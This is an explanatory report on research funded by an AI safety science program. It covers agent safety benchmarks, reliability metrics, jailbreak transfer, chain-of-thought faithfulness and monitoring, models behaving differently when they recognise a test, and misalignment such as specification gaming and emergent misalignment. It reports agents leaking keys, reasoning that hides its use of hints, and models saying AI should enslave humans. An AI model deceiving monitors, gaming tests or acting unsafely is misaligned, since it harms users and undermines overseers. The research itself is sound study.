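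Credit is also often hard to divide among funders. *SoSBench*, a benchmark of how safely models behave in six scientific fields, appeared in May 2025. Its acknowledgments list "Schmidt Science" and eight other funders but don't mention the program, so it is safer not to count the paper among the program's results.

### Agents in a simulated office

Maarten Sap and Graham Neubig's team at Carnegie Mellon took five months to publish. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) names the AI Safety Science program and the US defense research agency DARPA in its acknowledgments. The team put AI agents to work in a simulated office with a real web browser, file system, command line and messaging tool. Everything ran in a sealed-off environment with local copies of websites for sharing files and managing code. Other language models played colleagues and customers, some with bad intentions.

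The team wrote 80 tasks by hand, used GPT-4o to vary the social setting, and checked all 356 resulting tasks. In some, the user wants something harmful. In others, the user means well, but a simulated colleague tries to mislead the agent, or the quickest way to finish the job is unsafe.

Each task came with a script that checked the files, databases and websites afterward for specific damage. A script can't detect an attempt that failed, so the team also had a language model, GPT-4.1, review the agent's actions and written reasoning. GPT-4.1 judged that the seven models tested acted unsafely in 49 to 73 percent of the tasks in which they got far enough to face a risk. Between 35 and 49 percent of the runs stalled before that point, typically because the agent couldn't log in or find its way around a website.

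The table compares the results for two pairs of older and newer models. Its last two columns count only the runs that reached the risky point.

| Model | Stalled early | Unsafe according to the judge | Damage found by the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% | 66% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 35% | 53% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 51% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 49% | 49% |

Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o for almost every kind of user, and the judge's figures support this. But the scripts detected damage in about 18 percent of all tasks, including those that stalled, for GPT-4o and 34 percent for GPT-5. This is most likely because a more capable agent finishes more of what it starts, including things it should never have started. A developer who looked only at the judge's figures would conclude that the newer model was safer to deploy.

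The judge, GPT-4.1, was also too lenient. Two people reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's runs and labeled 72 percent of them unsafe, while the judge labeled only 36 percent unsafe. It often mistook an error message for a stalled task. It also missed cases where an agent carried out a harmful request without explicitly agreeing to it. The published rates are therefore probably too low.

The most useful finding may be that models were no safer with well-meaning users than with malicious ones. Claude Sonnet 3.7 acted unsafely in 30 percent of the tasks with a malicious user and 86 percent of those where nobody had bad intentions. In one task, GPT-4o wrote a secret access key into a shared code base, apparently because that was the easiest way to get the program running. Training a model to refuse requests that sound harmful doesn't prevent this, because the request sounds harmless.

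GPT-5, the newest model in the study, came out in August 2025, after the paper first appeared, so the team must have added it later. The percentages are a poor guide to models released in 2026. The office environment should stay useful for longer, since other researchers can add tasks to it and stronger agents will stall less often. But it needs upkeep, and the team says that writing more tasks is hard because each new setting needs working software.

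### Five nines

Narayanan's project seems to be "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents". Engineers use "five nines" to mean 99.999 percent. If an agent completes each step of a task with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins the whole task, it completes an *n*-step task with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99 percent per step, an agent finishes a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time, compared with about 99.9 percent of the time at five nines.

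Real steps aren't independent. The formula is too pessimistic when an agent notices and repairs its mistakes. An agent may also misunderstand the task at the start and get every later step wrong, so its failures cluster in a way the formula doesn't describe well. The arithmetic still shows why an error rate that sounds excellent for one answer can be far too high for a long job.

To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent has reached five nines, meaning it fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, a tester would need about 300,000 independent attempts without a failure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead ran each task five times and looked at how agents failed as well as how often. The paper first appeared in February 2026, a year after the award. It acknowledges support from Schmidt Sciences and four other funders without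 naming the program, but Narayanan is a co-author, and Schmidt Sciences' *Arvind Narayanan* lists him as one of the program's grantees.

The team borrowed its framework from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures kill people. It asked whether an agent gets the same result each time (consistency), copes with small changes (robustness), knows when it is likely to be wrong (predictability), and avoids serious harm when it fails (safety). Twelve measures cover these four properties. The one for consistent outcomes is

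*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²,

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p*ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task *t*. Suppose one agent always succeeds at six of ten tasks and always fails at the other four. Another succeeds at every task in three runs out of five. Both have an accuracy of 60 percent. The consistency of the predictable agent is 1 and that of the erratic one is 0.04. Someone could give the predictable agent the six tasks it can do and keep the rest for people, whereas there's no task that the erratic agent can safely take over.

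Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models acted as agents on 165 general tasks involving web searches and files, from the GAIA benchmark, and 26 customer service cases from τ-bench. The team repeated each task, reworded its instructions in five ways, made the agents' tools fail 20 percent of the time, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence.

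Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on the customer service cases and hardly at all on the general assignments. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone only reworded the request. Newer models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rates, but on the general assignments they were no better at identifying which answers were wrong, and some of the latest were worse. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways and don't always use the same one.

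The formula for *C* gives some support to the view that reliability is not separate from capability and will arrive once agents are accurate enough. An agent that succeeds at every task 90 percent of the time has a consistency of 0.64, and one that succeeds 99 percent of the time has a consistency of 0.96, so an almost perfect agent is automatically consistent. But on hard tasks, today's agents have become much more accurate without a matching rise in consistency. The team kept safety out of its overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. Serious violations were rare in the best models. The most common kind in customer service was a wrong charge or refund.

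The study covers only two benchmarks, uses one way of connecting the models to their tools for each, and relies on a language model to judge violations. Its finding still holds for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which the current version includes. Newer models will need new runs, but the measures can stay the same, and the team keeps its results on a public dashboard. A company could use the measures now by setting a minimum consistency that an agent must meet before it works unsupervised. The study is a good example of work that can be used soon and whose method, at least, is reasonably durable.

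### Faulty questions

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 customer service cases because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Leaving out the faulty cases improved almost every agent's predictability. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

BenchCraft, a project by Ziang Xiao of Johns Hopkins University and Susu Zhang of the University of Illinois, addresses the design of benchmarks directly. Its title promises a toolkit for valid and efficient benchmarks based on measurement theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed for exams. In a standard model from that field, a test-taker of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

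*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers. The information that one answer gives about θ is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). With *a* = 1, that comes to 0.25 for a question the model has an even chance of answering and only 0.03 for one it answers 97 percent of the time. An easy question is therefore worth about a ninth as much, and a well-chosen short test can be as precise as a much longer one. The same model helps to find wrong answer keys. If stronger models do worse on a question than weaker ones, *a* comes out negative, and someone should check the key.

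Measurement theory is nearly a century old and clearly durable, but it is less certain how far it applies to AI. The measurement model above assumes that one number captures ability and that answers to different questions are independent once ability is known. Both assumptions fail for an AI model that has memorized half of a benchmark.

### Conformal prediction

Sharon Li, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wants to give formal guarantees for the output of language models. She starts from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence into a set of answers with a known error rate.

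Suppose a model assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question. Define its score on a question as one minus the probability it gave to the correct answer, so that a high score means the model was badly wrong. A tester collects *n* calibration questions with known answers, computes the scores, and chooses an acceptable error rate α. The threshold is the

⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score,

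where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 questions and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest. If that score is 0.8, then for each new question the tester keeps every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.2. A confident model will usually leave one answer in the set and an unsure one may leave several or, if it spreads its probabilities thinly enough, none.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new question and the 99 calibration questions were equally likely to have come in any order, the new question's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore falls in the lowest 90 places 90 percent of the time, and in those cases the set contains the correct answer. This holds regardless of how the model works or how good it is, although a poor model produces large sets.

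Very low error rates again require many tests, because the formula gives a usable threshold only if *n* + 1 is at least 1/α. A 1 percent error rate requires at least 99 calibration questions, and 99.999 percent reliability would require at least 99,999.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If the set contains the right answer for 99 percent of easy questions and 54 percent of hard ones, and a fifth of the questions are hard, the overall figure is still 90 percent. For a hospital that used the system mainly for difficult cases, the set would contain the right answer little more than half the time.

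Schmidt Sciences' *Sharon Li* acknowledges that language models add problems of their own. They write answers one piece at a time, and the number of possible answers is practically unlimited, so nobody can list them all and keep the likely ones. Two different sentences may also mean the same thing. One workaround is to apply the threshold to each claim in an answer and delete the doubtful ones until, with a chosen probability, everything left is true. This requires someone to check the claims in the calibration answers, and an answer that loses most of its claims may be safe but useless.

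Schmidt Sciences describes Li's plan without naming a resulting paper. A tester with a few hundred checked examples can apply the general method in an afternoon. The theorem will hold for every future model, but the threshold stops being valid as soon as the developer updates the model or its users start asking different things.

### Attacks that transfer

Attackers' requests are the least likely to resemble a calibration set, because attackers choose them to get past a safeguard. Kolter's project is meant to find out why an attack developed for one model often works on others. Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* cites research from 2023 that got around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard.

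How long a defense will last depends partly on why attacks transfer between models. If they transfer because all large models learn similar patterns from similar text, new models will probably have the same weakness whichever company makes them. If they transfer because of similar safety training, developers could reduce the weakness by training their models differently. The 2024 agenda included the question of whether results from small or open models hold for larger and later ones, and in this case they sometimes do. A good explanation might help university researchers predict which other findings will carry over to commercial models they can't examine.

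The university published its announcement at the start of the project and included no results. Developers would probably take longer to use an explanation of transfer than a benchmark, because they would first have to turn the explanation into a new kind of training.

### Scientist AI

Bengio's grant supports a small part of his Cautious Scientist AI agenda, which ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* describes as a search for efficient ways to guarantee that an AI system won't take harmful actions. The intended system would explain and predict things without pursuing goals in the world. Among other uses, it would check an agent's proposed actions and block any that are too risky. As a first step, his project for Schmidt Sciences was to derive such a guardrail from an existing language model.

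Mila's researcher page *Pietro Greiner* includes the abstract of a theoretical paper that predates the award. The paper discusses how to put an upper limit on the probability that an action violates a safety rule, which would give a guardrail a number to act on. Several explanations of a situation may fit the evidence, and nobody knows which is true, so the paper proposes looking for explanations that are both plausible and alarming.

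Suppose an agent wants to delete some old backups to free up space. This simplified example has three hypotheses about the files:

| Hypothesis | Probability given the evidence | Probability of harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs them | 90% | 0.1% |
| One department still uses them | 9% | 20% |
| They are the only copy of legal records | 1% | 90% |

The average probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 2.8 percent. A guardrail with a limit of 5 percent would allow the deletion. A cautious guardrail would instead use the highest probability of harm among hypotheses that are at least, say, 5 percent likely. That is 20 percent, so the guardrail would block the deletion until someone had asked the department.

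The cautious rule is safer only if the true hypothesis is on the list and passes the cutoff. In the example, if the files really are the only copy of legal records, the true risk is 90 percent and the guardrail has underestimated it. Lowering the cutoff to 1 percent would fix that, but with enough unlikely hypotheses on the list, the guardrail would block nearly everything. For actions in the real world, no one can write out all the hypotheses or calculate their probabilities exactly. A language model could suggest hypotheses and estimate the probabilities, which is presumably why Bengio wanted to start from one, but the guarantee would then depend on how accurate its estimates are. An agent more capable than its guardrail might also find an action whose harm the guardrail can't predict.

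Less than four months after the award, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build Scientist AI. It started with more than 15 researchers and $30 million from one of Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organizations, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, according to The Star's *AI pioneer launches research group to help build safer agents* (2025). The $30 million is three times the combined budget of all 27 projects. LawZero, which grew out of Mila, also hopes to use such systems to speed up scientific discovery. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has since given it a grant for Scientist AI. This other funding will make it hard to tell what the original award contributed.

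Of these projects, this one comes closest to long-horizon theoretical work. A limit on the probability of harm applies to any agent because it depends on the proposed action, not the model proposing it. A rough guardrail could be built from a current language model within the length of an ordinary grant, but one with a real guarantee requires reliable probabilities for hypotheses about the open world, and nobody knows how long it will take before someone can compute them.

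## The 2025 call on reasoning models

OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, the same month that Schmidt Sciences published its first agenda. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers usually train one by having it attempt many problems whose answers software can check, such as arithmetic or coding problems, and making it more likely to produce the kinds of text that led to correct answers. They can also improve the finished model's answers by letting it write for longer. The extra computation is called inference-time or test-time compute. By early 2025, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek also had reasoning models.

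None of the nine questions in the 2024 agenda was about chains of thought. The new reasoning models seemed to give safety researchers their first readable account of how a model arrived at an answer. But their training rewards correct answers, and nothing in it directly rewards an accurate account.

### The call

Schmidt Sciences launched its call on 13 March 2025. It asked applicants to identify the most critical safety challenge or opportunity that inference-time compute had created and to explain how they would address it. Applicants had until 30 April to answer in at most 500 words. The staff then invited some of them to submit full proposals, for up to $500,000 over 12 to 18 months. In a notice on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, Schmidt Sciences described the new paradigm as poorly understood and asked for teams that could start quickly. In the call, it requested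 "swiftly conducted novel research".

Projects were supposed to begin in the third quarter of 2025. A 12-month project that started on 1 July 2025 would have finished at the end of June 2026, and an 18-month project that started on 30 September 2025 will finish at the end of March 2027. Some projects may have started later. Tech Policy Lab announced Aylin Caliskan's grant in April 2026, but it described the grant as a 2025 award, and universities often announce awards long after receiving them.

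To save the teams time, Schmidt Sciences offered computing power through the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and credits for using OpenAI's models. The credits were less useful for studying chains of thought, because OpenAI didn't show outsiders the full text of its models' reasoning. Researchers who needed the full text, or who wanted to look inside a model, had to use open-weight models, whose parameters are public.

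The call excluded policy and governance, organizational guidelines, and evaluations or red-teaming that depend on people, although it welcomed technical research on people working with reasoning models. It also excluded broad alignment theory, catastrophic risks, conventional formal verification and safety work on other stages of training, but only if the work was unrelated to inference-time compute. These exclusions were looser than those in 2024. For example, a project on whether longer reasoning makes a model better at cyberattacks could have qualified in 2025 but not in 2024. A project on a general theory of how any AI system could come to share its developers' goals would have been unlikely to qualify in either year.

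### The 20 projects

Schmidt Sciences lists 20 projects on inference-time compute, so the round cost at most $10 million, the same as the first. The list gives titles but not grantees or end dates. The grouping below is the author's own.

| Question | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Can people trust and use the chain of thought? | 6 | Faithfulness measured by running code; faithfulness in general; reasoning that never becomes text; legibility; the value of monitoring; motivated reasoning |
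| How do reasoning models behave, and what new risks do they bring? | 4 | Emerging risks; behavior under observation; goal-directed agents; models with deliberately planted flaws |
| What can extra reasoning not do? | 2 | Fundamental limits; well-founded confidence |
| How can developers make reasoning models safer? | 8 | Interventions during reasoning; robots; reward hacking; decoding with foresight; removal of sensitive knowledge; moral scaffolding; priority among instructions; richer feedback |

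Eight of the 20 projects aim to make models safer, compared with five of the first 27. The title "Reasoning with Foresight: Safe Inference via Q-Value Guided Decoding" refers to a known technique that shows how such a project can work without retraining the model. At each step the model gives every possible continuation *x* a probability *p*(*x*). A second program estimates *Q*(*x*), how well things are likely to turn out after *x*, and the system chooses with probabilities proportional to

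*p*(*x*) e^(*Q*(*x*)/β),

where a smaller β gives safety more weight. Suppose a model gives a risky continuation 80 percent and a safe one 20 percent, with *Q* values of 0 and 1. If β = 0.5, the safe continuation's share rises to about 65 percent. The method depends on the accuracy of *Q*, which has to anticipate harm that may come many steps later.

A few universities have identified grantees. According to UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, Sijia Liu of Michigan State University leads a project with Atlas Wang and Huan Zhang on the "unlearning gap". A model trained to keep sensitive information out of its answers may still include it in its chain of thought, and the team wants to remove it from both. Vasilis Syrgkanis of Stanford and Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon are trying to make chains of thought reflect how models actually arrive at their answers, according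 to Stanford MS&E's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award*.

Papers that clearly come from these grants are hard to find. Research by other groups on the same questions gives a better idea of what the grantees can hope to learn.

### Whether the reasoning explains the answer

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. They can't observe that process directly, so they test faithfulness by changing something and observing the effect.

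In one test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that the answer is C, which is wrong. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. The researcher then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. If 200 answers out of 1,000 switch and the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those cases, the model has disclosed its use of the hint in 25 percent of the switched answers. The researcher also has to allow for answers that would have changed without the hint, since models don't always give the same answer twice.

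According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), Turpin and colleagues used this method on earlier models and found that suggesting an answer or reordering the options could change a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found the same problem in reasoning models. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they tested six kinds of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

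These figures don't mean that the rest of the reasoning was false. The subtitle of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) states the objection that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A doctor explaining a diagnosis may accurately describe the decisive symptoms but leave out a colleague's earlier remark. The explanation is incomplete, but it could still help another doctor find a mistake. The hint test is better evidence about omissions than about whether the written steps contributed to the answer.

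Editing the steps tests this more directly. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* describes three versions from Lanham and colleagues, in which the researcher makes the model answer without reasoning, inserts a mistake into the reasoning, or paraphrases it. Suppose a model works out the price of seven tickets at $12 each with a $10 discount, and writes "7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 10 = 74". The researcher changes the first 84 to 94, deletes what follows and lets the model continue. If the model answers 84, it used the edited step, but if it still answers 74, it may not have been relying on the written step.

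But a model that corrects the mistake also answers 74. This is a problem for research on reasoning models, which often check their own work. To tell whether the model corrected the mistake or ignored it, a researcher would have to rely on the continuation, the very text whose reliability is in question. The Schmidt Sciences project on code execution may avoid some of this difficulty. If a model states its reasoning as a program, anyone can run the program and see whether the stated steps give the stated answer. That would show that the steps are enough to produce the answer, although the model could still have found it some other way.

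### Limits of extra reasoning

There is a theoretical reason to expect the written steps to matter on hard problems. Most language models are transformers, which do only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text they write. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) explains that transformers therefore have to put intermediate work into text when a task is difficult enough.

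In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) worked out how much text some problems require. They used a simplified mathematical description of a language model, in which only a limited amount of information can pass from an earlier part of the input to a later part. One of the problems they studied is deciding whether a list of zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros.

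If a list of 1,000 digits is cut in half, the first half can contain from 0 to 500 ones, so reporting the exact count to the second half takes almost 9 bits. If only 4 bits can pass, they can distinguish at most 16 cases, so at least two different counts must produce the same message. For some second halves, one of those counts makes ones the majority and the other doesn't, so the model will get at least one of the two lists wrong. The simplified model can also look back at a few individual digits, but these rarely determine the majority.

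The model can get around this bottleneck by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that a list of *n* digits requires Ω(*n*) pieces of reasoning text, so for long lists the minimum grows at least in proportion to *n*. They proved the same for a problem about matching triplets and for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. They also constructed procedures that need about this much text, so the bounds can't be raised much. When they tested leading reasoning models on these tasks, the amount of text grew roughly in line with the theory, and the models failed when they were limited to less.

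The theorem supports the idea that on some tasks a model does part of the necessary computation in its chain of thought. It doesn't guarantee that a person could follow that computation. It also concerns the minimum text a model needs, and a model may not write that much. *RELIC* (2025) gave models the rules of an artificial language and asked whether strings of symbols belonged to it. The computation required grows faster than the length of the string. The models' reasoning grew more slowly, peaked at about 10 percent of the permitted length, and then got shorter as the strings got longer. This happened around the point where the models switched from applying the rules to guessing. A model that reasons carefully through a short test may therefore behave differently on a longer version of the same task.

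Another limit comes from what the model has learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) considers every method that queries a fixed model without outside sources, including long chains of thought and majority votes among many answers. The paper proves that none of them can produce information about a fact beyond what the trained model already contains. If there are *M* equally likely answers and the model contains *I* bits of information about which is right, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

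accuracy ≤ (*I* + 1) / log₂ *M*.

With 1,024 possible answers and 3 bits of information, accuracy can't exceed 40 percent however long the model thinks. If the model answers 90 percent of the questions, it must get at least 50 percent of all the questions wrong. A developer can reduce such errors by giving the model a search engine or by training it to say that it doesn't know, but not through more reasoning alone. The limit matters much less in mathematics, where the answer follows from the question and the difficulty lies in the computation.

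Limits on a particular method can be less permanent. A common way to use more computation is to generate many independent answers and pick the one that a scoring program rates highest. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of being right, 50 attempts will include at least one right answer about 92 percent of the time, though the program still has to recognize it. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* describes a method that keeps only high-scoring answers and uses them to guide later attempts, which can use the same computation more efficiently. An evaluator who tests a model only with independent attempts might underestimate what someone else could get out of it.

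It isn't clear whether any of these results came from the program's project on "Fundamental Limitations of the Test Time Compute Paradigm". Like the guarantee for image classifiers, Tomlinson and colleagues' bounds should hold for later models, as long as those models meet the bounds' simplifying assumptions.

### Behavior under test

A safety test is of little use if a model behaves differently because it is being tested. Psychologists call such changes in people the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where workers seemed to become more productive because researchers were watching them. One of the 20 projects is "Investigating Hawthorne Effects in Large Reasoning Models". For language models, the usual term is evaluation awareness, which *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment. The term doesn't imply that a model is conscious.

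*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) was an early attempt to measure the effect. It probably wasn't part of the Schmidt Sciences project. Abdelnabi and Salem were both at Microsoft, while the call was for universities, nonprofits and public laboratories, and the paper came out in May 2025, before the grants were due to start. A later version is titled *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*.

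They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, each with a realistic version and a version containing an obviously fictional name or web address. They gave these to three open-weight reasoning models, and a language model acting as judge marked passages in the reasoning that mentioned a possible test. Then they looked at the models' internal activity during those passages, which is a long list of numbers *h*, and trained a simple classifier called a linear probe:

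*P*(test-related) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*m*₊ − *m*₋) · *h*)).

Here *m*₊ and *m*₋ are two lists of weights that the probe learns. The probe identified passages about testing with 93 to 95 percent accuracy. But the passages contained words about tests, so this isn't evidence that the probe could detect recognition that isn't expressed in the text.

They also used the probe to change the model's behavior. They found the 800 rows of the model's weights that were closest in direction to *m*₊ and added a multiple of *m*₊ to each. A positive multiple made the model write more about being tested, and a negative one made it write less. For QwQ, one of the three models, the positive edit raised the share of responses that mentioned a test from 18 to 58 percent, and the negative edit lowered it to below 1 percent.

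To see whether this affected behavior, Abdelnabi and Salem wrote another 150 pairs of harmful tasks that required a tool. In one pair, the first task asked the model to forge a transcript from Stanford University, and the second asked for one from "Test University". A model counted as complying if it used the tool. The table shows the percentage of the time each model complied.

| Model | Name in the task | Original model | Edited to mention tests less | Edited to mention tests more |
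|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Real | 36 | 29 | 56 |
| QwQ | Fictional | 70 | 53 | 85 |
| Qwen3 | Real | 20 | 42 | 22 |
| Qwen3 | Fictional | 38 | 68 | 42 |
| Distill-Qwen | Real | 12 | 9 | 28 |
| Distill-Qwen | Fictional | 21 | 15 | 40 |

All three original models complied much more often when the name was fictional. A tester who used only fictional names would have estimated QwQ's compliance rate at about twice its rate with real names. The models may have recognized that they were being tested, but they may also have complied more often because a forged transcript from a university that doesn't exist does less harm.

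The edits are harder to interpret. With around 150 tasks, each percentage has a standard error of roughly 3 or 4 points, so the small changes could be chance. Qwen3 complied far more often after the edit that suppressed talk of tests, and the authors conclude that such reasoning had been making it comply less. An edit to 800 rows might also have damaged its tendency to refuse in some other way, but that can't fully explain the result, because a similar edit made QwQ comply less. When the models gave ordinary written answers instead of using a tool, their compliance, as rated by the judge, did not change significantly after either edit.

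Later research distinguishes a model's ability to recognize a test from its tendency to act on that recognition. *EvalDetectBench* cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts on which leading models scored up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 on agent transcripts. Each score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal differences in how all six open-weight models it examined processed test and deployment prompts, with probe scores above 0.7 on the same scale.

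The evidence that this recognition changes behavior is weaker. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues found a compliance gap of more than 1 percent in only five of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues found that models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test in their reasoning. A large effect in one model is a reason to check others, but not to assume that every safety test is misleading by the same amount. The effect is also hard to correct for, because models differ and no single adjustment fits them all.

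Abdelnabi moved to an institute in Germany in October 2025 and has received public funding to continue this research, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety*. The funding comes from the Alignment Project, the coalition of funders that Schmidt Sciences joined in July 2025.

### What the companies found in the meantime

AI companies can read their own models' reasoning in full and didn't have to wait for a grant to study it. In July 2025, when the first of the 20 projects were due to begin, researchers from several companies and institutes published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They recommended that developers monitor chains of thought alongside other safety methods, and warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile.

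A monitor, usually another language model, reads a reasoning model's chain of thought to predict something about its behavior, such as whether it cheated on a task. The chain of thought doesn't have to be fully faithful for this to work, since it can leave out a great deal and still reveal the cheating. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly. In almost every setting, reading the reasoning worked substantially better than looking only at actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale companies then used didn't seem to make monitoring much harder.

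OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly while being easier to monitor. The longer reasoning takes more computation, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. A company could accept this extra computation only for risky tasks.

This gave a first answer to the question in the title of one of the program's projects, "Will Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Significantly Improve Safety?", within six months of the project's planned start. The grantees were too late to settle whether companies should take monitoring seriously, and it is hard to credit them with any of the companies' findings so far. They could still provide an independent check, which would be useful because OpenAI has a commercial interest in concluding that people can supervise its models, and its results may not hold for models trained in other ways. The Frontier Model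 Forum, an industry body, calls monitoring useful but easy to lose, and recommends standard tests whose results companies would publish with each new model. A good test from a project that ends in March 2027 could still become one of those standard tests.

This round is the closest the program has come to near-term empirical work, both in grant length and in how soon the results could be used. Most of the projects concern models that already existed, and eight aim at methods that a developer could try as soon as they work. But Schmidt Sciences also asked for "generalizable insights rather than isolated model evaluations", which are harder to deliver in 18 months. As in the first round, the methods should stay useful longer than the percentages they produce. Researchers can repeat the hint test on any model that shows its reasoning, and *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of open-weight models with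 no stated connection to the program, published its prompts and annotations so that others can do so. Abdelnabi and Salem's probe must be retrained for each model, although the procedure can be reused.

Even the more general methods assume that models will keep reasoning in text that people can read. Korbak warns that training could make chains of thought drift away from legible English, or that developers could switch to models that reason in internal numbers. A hint test that looks for a mention of the hint would then have no legible text to search. At least one of the 20 projects, "Faithfulness and Safety of Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning", is about models that reason in internal numbers.

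## The 2026 agenda and its larger grants

The 2025 call concerned one new kind of model, but the agenda behind the next call, Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), centers on misalignment, which can occur in any kind of model. Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system reliably steers toward and what its developers or users intend. The staff compare the development of leading AI systems to alchemy because developers add data and computing power, train for longer and hope that good behavior emerges. It often does, but nobody can predict with much confidence how long it will last once conditions change.

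The agenda has three aims. The first is to explain why models become misaligned and to forecast when they will. The second is to develop tests and remedies that still work outside the conditions they were developed in. The third is to oversee AI systems that are better at a task than the people or models supervising them, and to study the risks that arise when many agents interact, such as collusion. (Interacting agents were also the subject of a separate joint call in June.) The three aims cover 38 topics, and the largest group is evaluation, with eight topics. Most topics include several questions.

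### How models become misaligned

The staff use "goal" to mean whatever a system reliably steers toward in different situations, judging by its behavior. A goal in this sense might come from planning inside the model or from a collection of habits that happen to have the same effect. One of the agenda's questions is when describing a system as having goals helps predict its behavior.

A model can learn the wrong goal because its developers trained it on the wrong objective, a problem the staff call misspecification. Suppose a company rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. The model could write a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. The model would earn the full reward for a program that is useless to a customer. Researchers call this behavior specification gaming.

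An objective can also be underspecified, meaning that many different behaviors may satisfy it equally well on the training data. Training settles on one of them. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google showed this by training the same image classifier many times, changing only the random starting point. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy on distorted ones varied much more. A developer who tested them only on ordinary photographs would have had no reason to prefer one copy to another.

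Goal misgeneralization is a form of this problem in which the system stays competent but pursues something its developers didn't intend. In 2022 Rohin Shah and colleagues described an agent that earned rewards for visiting colored spheres in the right order. During training, it could succeed by following a partner that knew the order. When the team swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still navigated well, but it followed the partner and kept collecting penalties. The reward was correct throughout, so a better-written objective would not have prevented the failure.

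Schmidt Sciences wants to know how to distinguish failures like these from ordinary confusion. One possible sign is that the mistakes all serve the same end, as they did with Shah's agent, whereas a confused agent would make scattered ones. Another approach is to look inside the model for a substitute objective, such as user approval in place of helpfulness, before the two lead to different behavior.

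Forecasting misalignment is harder still. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 percent of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The agenda calls for research into which early signals, such as details of the training data or of a model's internal representations, could predict such failures. These predictions have to be tested on later models. A team with a three-year grant could do this when the next generation of models came out, which would have been difficult under the 12- to 18-month grants of 2025.

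### A deception test that measures obedience

Construct validity is evidence that a test measures the property it is meant to measure. It matters less for arithmetic, where getting the right answer is close to the skill being tested. Nobody can observe honesty or deceptiveness directly, so a test's designers have to argue that the answers reveal these traits.

A deception benchmark might have 200 conversations, in each of which the model works for a business and receives an instruction that the customer can't see. At a used-car dealer's, the instruction is to hide that a car has been in an accident. The customer asks about accidents, and the benchmark counts the model as deceptive if it denies that there was one. If model A lies in 80 percent of the conversations and model B in 34 percent, B looks much more honest.

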